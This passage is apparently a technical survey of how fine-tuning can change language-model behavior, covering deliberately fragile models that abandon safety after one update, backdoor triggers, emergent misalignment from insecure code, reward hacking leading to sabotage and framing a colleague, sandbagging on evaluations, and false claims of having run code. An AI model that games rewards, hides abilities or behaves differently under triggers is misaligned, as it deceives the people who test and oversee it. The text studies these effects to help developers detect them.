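Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that it only amplifies an existing bias. Reinforcement learning changes "principal" weights, the ones most closely tied to a matrix's strongest patterns, less often than chance would predict. Yet TinyLoRA, which only recombines the strongest patterns, also improves math scores. So knowing which weights an update changed, or how many, isn't enough to predict its effect.

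### Single weights that matter greatly

In some models, changing a single weight can have a very large effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's about 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%, while the altered model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

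They then restored that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others instead, which lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The restored weight, which they call a super weight, isn't the largest in the model, but it sits in an early layer and produces an unusually large signal that later layers carry forward.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models by zeroing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its influence.

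Subramanian and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their training experiments by keeping the number of trained weights fixed. OLMo-1B started at 60.7% accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy fell to 26.3% when they trained only 4,096 weights that they had identified as super weights, but rose to 64.2% when they trained only 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer.

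Zeroing a super weight is a drastic change to that one weight, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make it. The damage is also easy to notice, since a model that produces gibberish will fail almost any test. An overseer has more to fear from an update that leaves the model fluent and competent but changes how it responds to certain requests.

### Identical answers, different reactions to training

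These measures all describe the update, but its effect also depends on how the starting model stores what it has learned. Two networks with the same architecture can give identical answers to every question, yet the same training step can change their behavior in very different ways.

Suppose a network with two weights computes f = w₂·w₁·x, and the loss is f itself. The training example is x = 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. At x = 1, the gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂, and the gradient with respect to w₂ is w₁.

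- If both weights are 1, each falls by 0.01 to 0.99. The output goes from 1 to 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.
- If w₁ is 0.01 and w₂ is 100, the output also starts at 1. But w₁ falls by 0.01 × 100 = 1, to −0.99, while w₂ hardly moves. The new output is about −99.

Before the step, both networks return the number they receive, so no set of inputs would distinguish them. But the second is much more sensitive to changes in its weights: the slope of f is about 1.4 in the first network and 100 in the second. No single K works for every choice of weights, because the slope grows with the weights.

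Part of the difference arises because the second network's weights moved further, about 1 compared with 0.014. A cap on distance would therefore help. But if the second network also stopped after moving 0.014, its output would still fall by about 1.4, roughly 70 times as much as the first network's.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turn this effect into a general result about testing. Their construction concerns two neighboring layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, that together compute W₂W₁x. Pick any invertible matrix A and replace the weights with

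W₁' = AW₁ and W₂' = W₂A⁻¹

The product is W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁, so every answer stays the same. In the example with two weights, A is the number 0.01.

A cancels out of the answers but not out of the training step, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other. In the two-weight network, the output at x = 1 after a step with learning rate η is

w₁w₂ − η(w₁² + w₂²) + η²w₁w₂

The function determines the product w₁w₂, but the builder can make w₁² + w₂² as large as they like. With matrices, the builder can choose A so that one step makes the network give any chosen output on a chosen input.

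Bakman and colleagues state the theorems using a set of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give to it. They call a model aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and robust to some training data if it stays aligned after one gradient step on those data, whatever the size of the step.

The first theorem has two parts, which hold under mild conditions for any training data and any nonempty set of forbidden pairs. First, an aligned model need not be robust. Second, a black-box test, which examines only a model's answers, cannot certify that the model is robust, even with unlimited questions. For any robust model that passes such a test, there is a fragile model that gives the same answers and so must also pass.

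The second theorem shows that there is no upper limit on the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model and appear after a single step. This number can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. The proof treats each forbidden answer as an equation that A must satisfy. If the hidden layer is wide enough, there are more unknowns than equations, so a suitable A exists.

The theorems show that fragile models exist, but they don't give the probability of encountering one. They also cover only tests done before the update without examining the weights. Anyone who inspected the weights of the two-weight network would notice the 0.01 and the 100, and anyone who tested it again after the step would see the −99. The definition of robustness is also strict, because it allows steps of any size, while a developer can choose to take only small ones.

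### Language models built to be fragile

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile language models, using a training method instead of an explicit choice of A. They minimized

L(θ; good) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; benign); bad)

where L is the usual loss on the named examples. The first term rewards good answers from the current weights. The second term works out where the weights would be after one step on harmless data, then rewards bad answers from there. The harmless data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Because the exact gradient of the second term is too expensive to compute for large models, the researchers used an approximation.

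They applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with separate good and bad examples for three kinds of behavior. The bad examples were harmful replies for jailbreak safety, deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions for honesty, and, for privacy, facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows Llama's results before and after one step on the Alpaca examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

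| Test | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Leakage of private facts (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Mistral's results were similar. Its fragile version dropped from 94.8% safe replies to 4.4% and from 61.4% correct trivia answers to 12.6%, and it went from no leakage to full leakage. In the privacy experiment, the models kept most of their general ability after the step, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the leak.

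The direction of the step mattered a great deal. After one step with the same learning rate on GSM8K math problems instead of Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama still gave safe replies 92.3% of the time and leaked no private facts. Alpaca examples not used in training triggered the bad behavior almost as strongly as the original 32. After a step on examples from Dolly, another general instruction dataset, the model gave safe replies only 22.3% of the time and leaked every private fact, but its honesty hardly changed.

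Step size mattered too, which gives some support for trusting small updates. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the method failed, and the resulting models either did badly on the tests before the step or didn't get much worse after it. With a learning rate of 0.001, even a step on GSM8K problems made the fragile Llama comply with harmful requests. Each experiment took only one step, so the results don't show how many smaller steps would add up to the same effect.

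Bakman and colleagues also tested the prediction about capacity by training Llama to hide random sequences of tokens. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10% before the step and at least 90% after it. The number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank of the LoRA matrices as they raised it from 2 to 16, which increases the number of trainable parameters.

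Bakman and colleagues built all these fragile models on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. The original models in the table hardly changed after one step, which fits the intuition about small updates. The researchers think milder versions could arise naturally, such as a model that goes wrong after many harmless updates, but they leave open how common this is.

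The paper mentions another gap between its theorems and its experiments. The fragile language models don't give exactly the same answers as the originals, so a thorough enough set of questions might expose them. The paper replies that a builder who knows the questions can add them to the good examples. That works for published benchmarks, but a buyer who keeps some test questions secret would have a better chance of exposing a fragile model.

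The risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained. Suppose the insurance company downloads its assistant from an unfamiliar supplier, tests it thoroughly, and then starts its weekly updates. The tests show how the downloaded version behaves, but they can't rule out that the first update will trigger behavior the supplier hid in it. The company can protect itself by applying each update to a copy and testing the copy before any customer uses it. The trial should use the same data and learning rate as the real update. A step on ordinary instructions damaged the fragile Llama, and a trial on math problems would have missed most of that damage.

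## Checking for changes outside the trained task

Bakman and colleagues made their models fragile on purpose, but fine-tuning can also change an ordinary model's behavior far outside the task its developer chose. An insurance company that fine-tunes its assistant on claims will naturally test it on claims, so the company could easily miss such a change.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

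In the best-known demonstration, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises. In each exercise, a user asks for help with code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, adding no warning or comment. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time on new exercises, as expected from the training.

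The researchers then asked both models eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, whom they would invite to a dinner party, and how to make money quickly. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned one gave them about 20% of the time, even though its fine-tuning data contained only code. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and harmful or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after training on one narrow kind.

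GPT-4o also graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. According to the paper's supplement, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. The researchers excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so the 20% doesn't include incoherent answers. But it is an average over selected questions, not an estimate of how often customers would see misaligned answers.

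In control experiments, training on secure answers to the same requests didn't produce similar misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code also didn't produce it when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes. Only the requests differed from the original training data, which led Betley and colleagues to suggest that both the content of the assistant's answers and the intent behind them affect what the model learns.

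A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it didn't show the broad misalignment seen in the models fine-tuned on insecure code. Those models typically kept refusing explicit requests for harm but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A company that tests only whether its assistant refuses harmful requests could therefore miss this misalignment.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models such as GPT-4o-mini and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Testing an update on a smaller, cheaper model may therefore fail to reveal changes that it would cause in the intended model.

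### Cues that bring the behavior out

Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can produce a backdoored model, which is misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. A tester who doesn't include the trigger won't see the misalignment.

A similar gap can appear even when nobody plans a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to answer inside a Python template, making the prompts more like the training data, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, and the effect persisted at 5%.

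A topic can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful. All the harmful recipes were for fish dishes. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

These experiments also weaken one of the reassuring controls. After training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from that training. This misalignment had not shown up on the original questions.

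### Very small updates and rewarded cheating

Making the update small doesn't prevent behavior from changing outside the trained task. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recreated the setup by adding a single rank-1 adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on risky financial advice, the model again gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

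At rank 1, LoRA's matrix A is a single column, a, and B is a single row, b, so a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs only 8,192 trained numbers. When the layer receives an input x, the update adds

(b·x)a

to its output. Because b·x is just one number, the update always pushes the output along the same line, and the input determines only how hard and which way.

Suppose a model is trained on bad medical advice. The change would stay confined to medicine if b·x were close to zero for every other kind of question. But the loss is computed only from answers to medical questions, so minimizing it doesn't require b·x to be close to zero for other questions.

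Reinforcement learning can have the same effect when the scoring is flawed. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny then reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to pass them by cheating.

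Training took only 24 steps. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end, and its misalignment in other situations rose as the cheating began. In one of those situations, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

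How far misalignment spread depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When Jose and Stastny added a statement that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but ended up about as aligned as models that hadn't learned to. This fits the idea that implied intent matters. But the protection may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found in their own fine-tuning experiments that prompts resembling the inoculation statement, including some with the opposite meaning, brought the misalignment back. Jose and Stastny also mention a replication by others in which the method had no measurable benefit.

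They tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents. Interviewing the model before reinforcement learning would have led people to expect lower scores, because it described reward hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged.

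### Why training finds the broad solution

A model that learns from bad medical advice could in principle learn a narrow rule: give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that such a solution exists. They found it by adding a KL divergence term to the loss. For the insurance company, a loss of this kind would be

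L(θ; claims data) + λ·KL(new model, original model)

where the second term compares the two models' answers on questions that have nothing to do with claims, and λ sets how heavily to penalize differences. Without such a term, training arrived at the broad solution.

To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared how the model represents the two solutions internally. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear representation is a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving the activations along it makes the model behave more, or less, in a certain way. The researchers found one direction for general misalignment and another for the narrow kind, and compared them on three measures:

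- The general solution achieved a lower loss, which favors it directly.
- It was more robust to perturbations, meaning that it kept working better when the researchers disturbed it. Training steps are noisy, and a solution that tolerates noise is easier to reach and keep.
- It had more influence in the pre-training distribution, the kind of text the model first learned from. This suggests that the model already used the distinction between generally good and bad answers, so fine-tuning had less to build.

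Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could reduce misalignment outside the trained task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. None produced a model that learned the task equally well but stayed meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so the models that learned the narrow task best also tended to change most outside it.

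These results show that training the same fixed architecture can produce a change in behavior that is confined to the trained task or one that extends beyond it, depending on what the loss penalizes. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### A shared persona, or distance from the data

Researchers disagree about what the broad solution consists of. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) explain it by features that represent types of character. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Soligo and colleagues report that models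 fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment.

If one shared feature causes the whole effect, confinement fails in many areas at once, but monitoring is fairly easy. An engineer could measure that feature after each update, and almost any open-ended question might reveal a problem.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the spread is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations for each training prompt as a list of numbers and averaged the lists. They also recorded its activations for each of 822 test prompts and calculated each prompt's distance from the training average as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.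 After fine-tuning, they had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers to the test prompts for "evilness".

The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. For the original models, the average was −0.07. A tester could therefore estimate before training which questions are most at risk of evil answers.

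This forecast would probably be less accurate for single prompts, because Li and colleagues plotted average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. A rank correlation also gives the order of the risks but not their size. A related forecast by Zhang and colleagues, based on activations before fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores.

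Li and colleagues also changed the format of training sets while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into programming functions that return the same advice. The code versions had a weaker effect than the advice versions in every model they tested, with an average drop of 52.5%. Most of the test questions ask for advice or opinions, so the result fits the finding that similarity to the training data matters.

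The shared direction was less universal than the persona account suggests. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). In the version trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised them to 15.3%. A monitor that tracks one of these directions could therefore miss misalignment that follows another, and a repair that removes the wrong direction could increase misalignment.

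Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to act evil. The fine-tuned models' answers varied with distance from the training data, while the prompted models' answers showed almost no overall relationship with it. The fine-tuned models differed in the same way from models that had only seen examples of evil answers in their context, which can cause misalignment without a weight update.

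This evidence counts strongly against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere. It counts less against a weaker version of the persona account, in which the model has several characters and the prompt affects which one appears. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this with the term "conditional personas". On either view, a good result on questions far from the trained task gives little reassurance about questions close to it.

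### Which kinds of nearness matter

Testers would benefit from knowing whether misalignment follows a topic or a type of request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 combinations. They fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time, then tested each model on all 12.

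Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to misbehave when summarizing medical text. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell a user what to do. If the insurance company trains its assistant to answer customers' questions about claims, it should test questions about health or money before summaries of claim forms.

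Some prompts also give a model more opportunity to behave badly. A model can easily give a harmful but coherent answer to an open question about a risky investment, but rarely to a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate this opportunity from the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

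The exact wording of a question can also matter. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed their meaning. The average evilness score for a question then varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these differences. A direction fitted to predict evilness did better, but its correlations with the scores were only 0.53 to 0.75.

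### How far the results extend

Most of these studies use older models and a small set of questions. For a broader comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested the resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. To avoid counting the trained task, they excluded test items in the same subject area as the training data.

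For each behavior, they measured how much of the remaining room for bad behavior the update had used up:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model was deceptive in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% after, Δ is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It was not clearly related to model size, unlike in the OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues tested. Ministral's result may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also did worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

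The two most recent models changed least, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but reached 0.425 for deception. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual architecture left LoRA with less to modify. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapter didn't modify the part that combines information from different tokens. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

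Their results show that relying on one overall score risks missing changes in specific behaviors. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues but increased discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Scores on the eight questions track the overall amount of change fairly well, but they don't identify which behaviors changed.

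### Whether more training repairs the damage

If a bad update can change behavior well beyond the trained task, a good one might too. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of topic and task. Most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero across a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it.

Such repairs can look faster and more lasting than they are when the good and bad examples differ in length. Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and about 40 of them seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when trained on the risky advice again. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again.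 They tested only one base model, but their result is a good reason to match the length and format of good and bad examples before drawing conclusions from a repair.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the adapter's weights. Turner and colleagues had reported that the weights suddenly changed direction around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in one phase of training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior, and later turns didn't predict behavior any better. So monitoring the adapter's weights can't replace testing what the model does.

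Further training may only partly fix a model's behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. A company that tries to train away the effects of a bad update therefore has to check whether the repair worked. It can avoid that check by restoring the previous checkpoint instead.

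### What screening the data can miss

A company can reduce the risk by removing bad examples before training, but it can't always recognize them. Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on even the most upvoted answers caused some. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow area can also cause broader misalignment. A legitimate attempt to make an assistant less cautious may therefore need the same checks.

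In subliminal learning, a student model takes on the traits of another AI model, its teacher, from training data that appear unrelated to them. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored its words. Screening that text isn't enough, because the teacher's scores also shape the student. The company would need to check how well aligned the teacher is.

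*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples. Judging each example separately, or testing a suspicious batch alone, therefore can't establish that the full dataset is safe.

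### Choosing what to sample

Tests of the updated model need to catch what screening misses. The insurance company could start with questions that share the task and format of its training data but not the topic. If it trains on chats in which customers ask what to do about a claim, it should ask the assistant what to do about an illness, a debt or a quarrel at work. It should also ask questions unrelated to insurance that include features of the training data, such as the company's usual system prompt, a claim number or the layout of its forms. The tests should also cover questions that differ more from the training data, because similarity to that data only roughly predicts the risk.

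The company should ask each question in several wordings and score behaviors such as deception, discrimination and harmful advice separately. Running the same test on the previous version shows which problems are new. If something has changed, the company can train another copy on the same prompts with answers that experts have checked. Domingues and colleagues used such controls for 12 of their datasets and found almost no misalignment in the controls. A difference between the two copies would therefore suggest that the training answers caused the change.

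The number of answers matters too. If a model gives a misaligned answer to a question with probability p, the chance that n independent answers all look fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

One of the seafood-related questions that Dubiński and colleagues asked produced misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time. A tester who sampled 100 answers to it would have about a 24% chance of seeing no misaligned ones, and would need about 213 answers to reduce that chance to 5%. For a problem that occurs once in a thousand answers, the tester would need about 3,000.

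Testing on this scale requires an automated judge, and judges make mistakes. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.6 between their judge's ratings and human ratings of 200 answers. People should therefore read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed. A clean result also applies only to the kinds of question in the test, however many there are; the recipe-trained model would have passed a test that asked only about road trips.

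## Checking for capabilities that training can bring out

Sampling an updated model's answers shows what the model does now, but not what the next update might bring out. A model can fail every test of an ability and still have it, and a little training may be enough to make it appear.

Suppose the insurance company's assistant writes clumsy Portuguese. If its pre-training text included millions of pages of Portuguese, a handful of examples might make it fluent, but if the text included none, the company would have to teach it the language. The assistant could get the same score today in either case, but the same small update would change it much more in the first.

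A latent capability is an ability that a model has but doesn't normally show, and elicitation is the process of bringing it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since nobody can try every prompt. It also leaves out capabilities that only training would bring out, which matter a great deal in a system that keeps training.

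### Measuring what the training had to supply

Teaching an ability usually takes far more data than eliciting one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this difference into a number. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, which is −log₂ p if the model gives that answer probability p. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 costs 8 bits. The excess description length is

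EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n·L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples. It estimates how much the model took from the training data that also helps with new cases.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss falls from 8 bits per answer to 1 bit. The first model improves fully after one example, so its losses add up to 8 + 999 = 1,007 bits and its EDL is 1,007 − 1,000 = 7 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 4.5 bits per answer, so its EDL is 4,500 − 1,000 = 3,500 bits. Both reach the same final loss, but training had to supply 500 times as much information to the second model.

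*Bits That Count*, a paper at ICML, reports that in real models, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures elicitation by the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. These results make it less surprising that TinyLoRA trained only 13 numbers.

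One example can have a large effect because it may only need to show the model which of its abilities the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model could already produce all three answers, and a single demonstration rules out two of them.

Learning the format of an answer can look like elicitation. If a test accepts only answers that begin "The answer is", a model's score will rise quickly at first without the model getting better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a real skill from a statistical shortcut that works on the test examples.

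Researchers can get stronger evidence by giving the same training to a control model that never had the ability. If the control improves just as much, the training taught the ability. If it barely improves, the first model must already have had most of what it needed.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Another approach is to let the untrained model try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

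pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves each of ten test problems on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, its pass@1 rises to 63% but its pass@100 falls to 70%. A user who tries each problem once would see a large improvement, but the trained model solves nothing that the original couldn't have solved with repeated attempts, and it can no longer solve three of the problems.

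This method works only if a correct answer is hard to guess. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@20 of 99.7%. The method can also miss a capability if the model gets too few attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of solving it within 100, so an evaluator who stops there would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model can't solve it.

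### Abilities locked behind a password

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can check. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the small model Pythia-1B whenever the password was missing, so an evaluator without the password would see poor code.

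The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked solutions to math problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from than a program does. Demonstrations from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

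Elicitation fell short in several situations:

- When a weaker model, Llama-7B, wrote the demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw.
- On explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the hidden level, probably because the model couldn't imitate those answers well.
- Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the others.

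They also tried training without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. That recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. It worked less well in math, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and was too weak to find good solutions. A model locked to produce random tokens never improved.

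Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove, though that was still a small number of demonstrations. But a model might hide an ability in a more complicated way than by checking for a password, and these experiments don't show how hard such an ability would be to elicit.

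### Auditing models without knowing what they hide

A later experiment tested whether evaluators could use these methods without knowing which models had a lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organizations into teams. One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Three were harmless and two were sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. The other team had to work out which were which.

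The evaluators spent 160 hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified one correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Training helped them catch that sandbagger, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

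That ambiguity makes deception harder to catch, but it matters much less for setting a limit on what a model could do after an update. That limit depends on the score after training, whatever the reason for the low score before. Demonstrations of other tasks failed to remove the sandbagging, which is more worrying because an evaluator who fine-tunes a model on general problems and sees no change has learned little about the specific ability in question. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals might resist elicitation better than password-locked ones.

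Evaluators may be able to bring out hidden capabilities without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's internal activations, tested on models that included eleven password-locked ones. The method needs about 40 pairs of recordings from honest and sandbagged answers. For the password-locked models, the honest recordings come from prompts with the password, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The method also fell short on models with an extra defense that scrambles the relevant activations.

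Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to look for hidden behaviors without knowing what triggers them. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behavior but let only a small, random share of the LoRA parameters change. Then they compare the result with what training all of those parameters achieves:

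R = (score with limited training) / (score with full training)

A high R suggests that the behavior was already there. The researchers measured R for three behaviors in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make this model claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

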